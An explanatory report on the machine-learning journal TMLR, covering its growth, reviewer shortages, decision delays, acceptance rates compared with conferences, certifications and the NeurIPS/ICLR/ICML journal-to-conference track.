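TMLR published 1,432 papers in 2025, according to ML Anthology's *TMLR 2025*, an independent index. That is 58% more than the 908 Cho and colleagues reported for 2024, which was itself up 65% on 2023. The true growth in 2025 may be slightly lower, because the 2024 count stops in mid-December. TMLR now publishes about a quarter as many papers as NeurIPS's main track.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
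|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | about 280 | 550 | 908 |
| Submissions per month | about 100 | about 100 | about 150 |
| Action editors | over 150 at launch | 202 | 418 |
| Reviewers | over 1,500 at launch | 2,098 | 2,026 |
| Median days to decision, short papers | – | 91 | 97 |

Submissions to TMLR reached 150 a month in 2024, the number Hadsell and colleagues had planned for at launch. At the ratio of papers to reviewers in that plan, the journal's 2,026 reviewers in 2024 could have handled about 200 a month.

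TMLR very probably exceeded its original limit of 150 submissions a month in 2025. It published 1,432 papers that year, and to do so within the limit it would have had to accept 80% of submissions. It has historically accepted about half, which would mean roughly 230 submissions a month. The founders had promised to close submissions temporarily if they ran out of capacity, but TMLR's news page lists no closures up to January 2026 except the winter breaks.

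### The shortage of responsive reviewers

TMLR nominally had plenty of reviewers in 2024. At three reviews each, 150 submissions a month need at most 5,400 reviews a year, or 2.7 per reviewer, compared with a default quota of six. But action editors said they had trouble finding reviewers who respond, and Cho and colleagues thought this might explain why decisions took six days longer than in 2023.

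The editors-in-chief invited the first author of every TMLR paper to become a reviewer, and action editors recruited more on their own. The reviewer pool still shrank by 72 people, partly because the editors were removing reviewers whose work fell short. They also promoted some of the most senior Expert Reviewers to action editor, which eased a shortage of action editors but probably took some of the best reviewers away from reviewing.

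A change to OpenReview now lets action editors invite people from outside the reviewer pool to review a single paper without joining it. The size of the pool therefore understates how many people review for TMLR. The AI reviews that TMLR began testing in July 2026 don't directly ease the reviewer shortage, since they are added to the human reviews.

### How long authors wait

In 2024, the median short paper got a decision after 97 days, well over the 60 to 70 days that TMLR's deadlines allow. The median for long papers was 113 days. Cho and colleagues compare the 97 days with 126 for NeurIPS 2024 and more than 200 for JMLR. The JMLR figure dates from 2021 and covers papers that are often much longer, but it leaves out any discussion between authors and reviewers.

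The 13 weeks that ICML planned for in 2026 are slightly less than TMLR's median, so TMLR isn't faster than every conference. But it reliably saves authors the wait for the next deadline.

*How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (Robertson, 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on delays. Zachary Robertson of Stanford used OpenReview's timestamps to measure the last stage of the process, from a paper's third review to its decision. TMLR's guidance implies that this should take no more than 35 days. Across 4,865 papers, the median was 45.2 days, and 82.5% took longer than 35.

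| Days since the third review | Share of papers with a decision |
|---|---|
| 28 | 4.3% |
| 35 | 17.5% |
| 42 | 39.6% |
| 57 | 75% |
| 72.5 | 90% |
| 116 | 99% |

The delay isn't new. The median was 41.5 days in 2022, when TMLR was small, and has been 45 or 46 days since 2023.

Robertson's article is from 6 February 2026 but says that the data were collected on 6 February 2025. The later year must be right, because about 28% of the papers in the data were rejections, which leaves about 3,500 acceptances, and TMLR had published only about half that many by December 2024. The article also gives the total number of submissions as both 5,844 and 5,784. The larger number fits the rest of the article better, and the main results don't depend on which is correct.

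Robertson counted only papers with at least three reviews and a decision. This left out about 400 submissions with fewer than three reviews, which Robertson describes as desk rejections and withdrawals. But TMLR doesn't make desk-rejected papers public, and Robertson collected the data without a login, so most of these were probably withdrawn papers or new ones still waiting for reviews.

Another 571 papers had three reviews but no decision. Robertson points out that slow papers are more likely to be in this group, so the true median is probably higher than 45 days. But even if all 571 were slower than the typical paper, the median would rise only to about 48 days. Some of the 571 may never get a decision, because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews.

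The audit can't show who caused the delays. Reviewers send their recommendations to the action editor privately, so a late decision could be the fault of the reviewers or the editor. It could also be nobody's fault, since TMLR lets action editors take extra time while authors and reviewers are still discussing a paper. Robertson didn't measure how often that happens.

Robertson also checked whether a long wait is a bad sign for authors:

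| Days from third review to decision | Papers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 15–35 | 851 | 26.9% |
| 35–55 | 2,636 | 27.9% |
| 55–75 | 957 | 28.4% |
| 75–100 | 330 | 30.5% |

The rejection rate rises a little, but the difference between the fastest and slowest groups is small enough to be due to chance. An author who has waited three months has little reason to expect bad news. Robertson concludes that the extra time "appears to be pure process latency", meaning that it adds nothing to the quality of the decision, but the data don't establish that. Authors may use the time to run another experiment or correct a claim, so a slow acceptance could produce a better paper than a fast one. To find out, someone would have to compare the first and final versions of the papers.

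Most of the excess delay seems to come before the stage Robertson measured. If a typical short paper takes 97 days, about 45 of them after the third review, then about 52 come before it, compared with the four weeks the timetable allows. The stage after the third review runs only about ten days over. This calculation is rough, because medians don't add up exactly and Robertson's figure includes long papers. But it fits the editors' explanation, since a paper can't get its third review until three reviewers have agreed to review it and finished. It also fits the slowdown in 2024, when the total time rose but the time after the third review stayed about the same.

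Robertson, who likes TMLR and stresses that volunteers run it, suggests either stricter follow-up with backup reviewers or publishing typical waiting times. The second would require very little from the journal. Authors plan job applications and grant proposals around these decisions, and a realistic estimate would be more useful to them than a target that most papers miss.

### Acceptance rates

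TMLR's acceptance rate for 2024 was 51% of all submissions, or 69% excluding those that authors withdrew or editors desk-rejected. Out of every 1,000 submissions, TMLR accepted about 510 and rejected about 230 after review. The other 260 were withdrawn or desk-rejected.

Conference acceptance rates also depend on which submissions are counted. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and accepted 5,355, which it reports as an acceptance rate of 27.4%. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers and the organisers desk-rejected 779. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that got a full decision.

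| | Accepted, out of all submissions | Accepted, out of papers with a decision after review |
|---|---|---|
| TMLR 2023 | 50% | 66% |
| TMLR 2024 | 51% | 69% |
| ICLR 2026 | 27% | 39% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 25% | – |

TMLR accepts nearly twice as large a share of papers as ICLR on either measure. Comparing TMLR's 69% with the 25% that NeurIPS reports would greatly exaggerate the gap.

Some of the gap must come from TMLR's lower bar for importance, but it's hard to tell how much. TMLR lets authors revise a paper repeatedly during the discussion, so some papers that start out with unsupported claims are eventually accepted. Authors also choose where to submit, and those with careful but unexciting work have good reason to prefer TMLR. Still, TMLR rejects about three in ten of the papers that complete review, even though reviewers aren't supposed to reject anything for being unimportant.

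### Indexing, certifications and well-known papers

The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which lists journals that are free to read, approved TMLR on 15 January 2025, a day after Scopus did. Cho and colleagues recalled that some of the universities asking for such listings were in South America and Europe. Cho and colleagues were still waiting for an answer from Web of Science. The bibliography dblp had added TMLR in 2023, but technical problems at dblp kept it from listing papers properly until sometime in 2024.

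The number of certifications has grown along with the journal, but they remain rare. The editors awarded 28 Survey Certifications in 2024, up from 14, and 22 Reproducibility Certifications, up from 8. That is about one certification of either kind for every 18 papers published. Featured Certifications rose from 22 to 33. The annual report dates that increase to 2022 and 2023, probably by mistake, since its other comparisons are between 2023 and 2024.

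TMLR has published some prominent work. "A Generalist Agent", the first winner of the Outstanding Certification, is DeepMind's paper on Gato, a single neural network that can play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Jiang and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Mantis* won in 2025, found that a model can learn to work with several images at once through inexpensive fine-tuning on instructions, without massive pretraining. On tests with single images, their model did about as well as two established models, CogVLM and Emu2.

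The 2025 papers also include "AI Agents That Matter", by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others, which critiques how researchers evaluate AI agents. Shah, one of the editors-in-chief, co-authored a dataset for testing software that matches papers to reviewers.

Several TMLR papers are about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2025 the journal published surveys of honesty in language models and of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. "An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety" takes an attacker's view of methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge. That September, TMLR (2025) announced a Survey Certification for a review of representation engineering, in which researchers read and alter a model's internal activity to understand or control its behaviour.

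TMLR's standard makes the most visible difference for reproducibility studies. In October 2023 the journal became a partner of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which encourages researchers to re-examine published results. In 2025 two teams each published a study of GNNBoundary, a method meant to explain the decisions of neural networks that work on graphs. A selective conference would have little reason to accept one such study, let alone two, unless the results were surprising.

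### Presenting TMLR papers at conferences

A journal paper doesn't come with a talk or a poster session, and researchers go to conferences partly to meet people who might be interested in their work. TMLR first addressed this with a website, the TMLR Infinite Conference, which has collected authors' video presentations since July 2023. Smaller conferences began to feature TMLR papers in person that summer, starting with CoLLAs, on lifelong learning, and AutoML, on automating machine learning. Conferences on graph learning and reinforcement learning joined them in 2024. The founders had hoped for arrangements like these when they opened the journal, and had invited small conferences and workshops to develop certifications with them.

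The three biggest conferences had already launched a joint track for presenting JMLR papers in August 2022, according to the *Announcement of new NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track* (2022). The track didn't include TMLR at first. The conferences took the idea from natural language processing, where researchers can present papers from the field's main journal at its conferences.

ICLR was the first of the three to invite TMLR authors. For its 2024 conference in Vienna, ICLR (2023) offered a poster to anyone whose TMLR paper had a Featured or Outstanding Certification. Few papers qualified, so the organisers widened eligibility for 2025. TMLR had started asking each submission's action editor whether the paper would suit ICLR, and ICLR planned to use those recommendations, along with reviews and certifications, to invite about 100 papers. The programme selected 75.

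In October 2025 TMLR joined the joint track and created the J2C (journal-to-conference) Certification for it. This was probably too late for that year's NeurIPS, held in December. NeurIPS (2025) featured 34 journal papers, of which 14 were from JMLR, 20 from the *Annals of Statistics*, and none from TMLR.

The current rules are in *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*, by Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray, who oversee the scheme. TMLR has close ties to the track through Larochelle and Murray. To qualify in 2026, a TMLR paper must meet four conditions:

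- TMLR published the final version on or after 1 January 2025.
- The paper has a J2C, Featured or Outstanding Certification.
- It doesn't contain contributions that the same authors have already published at a conference.
- The authors haven't already presented it through this track.

The third condition mostly affects JMLR, because TMLR doesn't accept extended conference papers. A Survey or Reproducibility Certification isn't enough by itself, so a prize-winning survey also needs one of the other three labels.

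Authors choose one of the three conferences and send it a request by its deadline. Nobody reviews the paper again. Each conference accepts every eligible request until it has 150 papers. That makes 450 places a year for TMLR and JMLR together. Even if JMLR's authors took none, there would be room for less than a third of the papers TMLR published in 2025.

The publication cutoff moves forward by a year every January. Papers published in 2025 are all eligible until the end of 2026, which gives one from early January almost two years and one from late December only about a year. The December paper's authors can still apply to present at all three conferences, but they have less than a month to apply for ICLR.

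TMLR was still awarding the new certification in June 2026, when it announced one for a paper on compressing language models to save memory (TMLR, 2026). Its authors can now present a poster at a major conference, but they can't list the paper as a conference publication because the conferences leave journal papers out of their proceedings.
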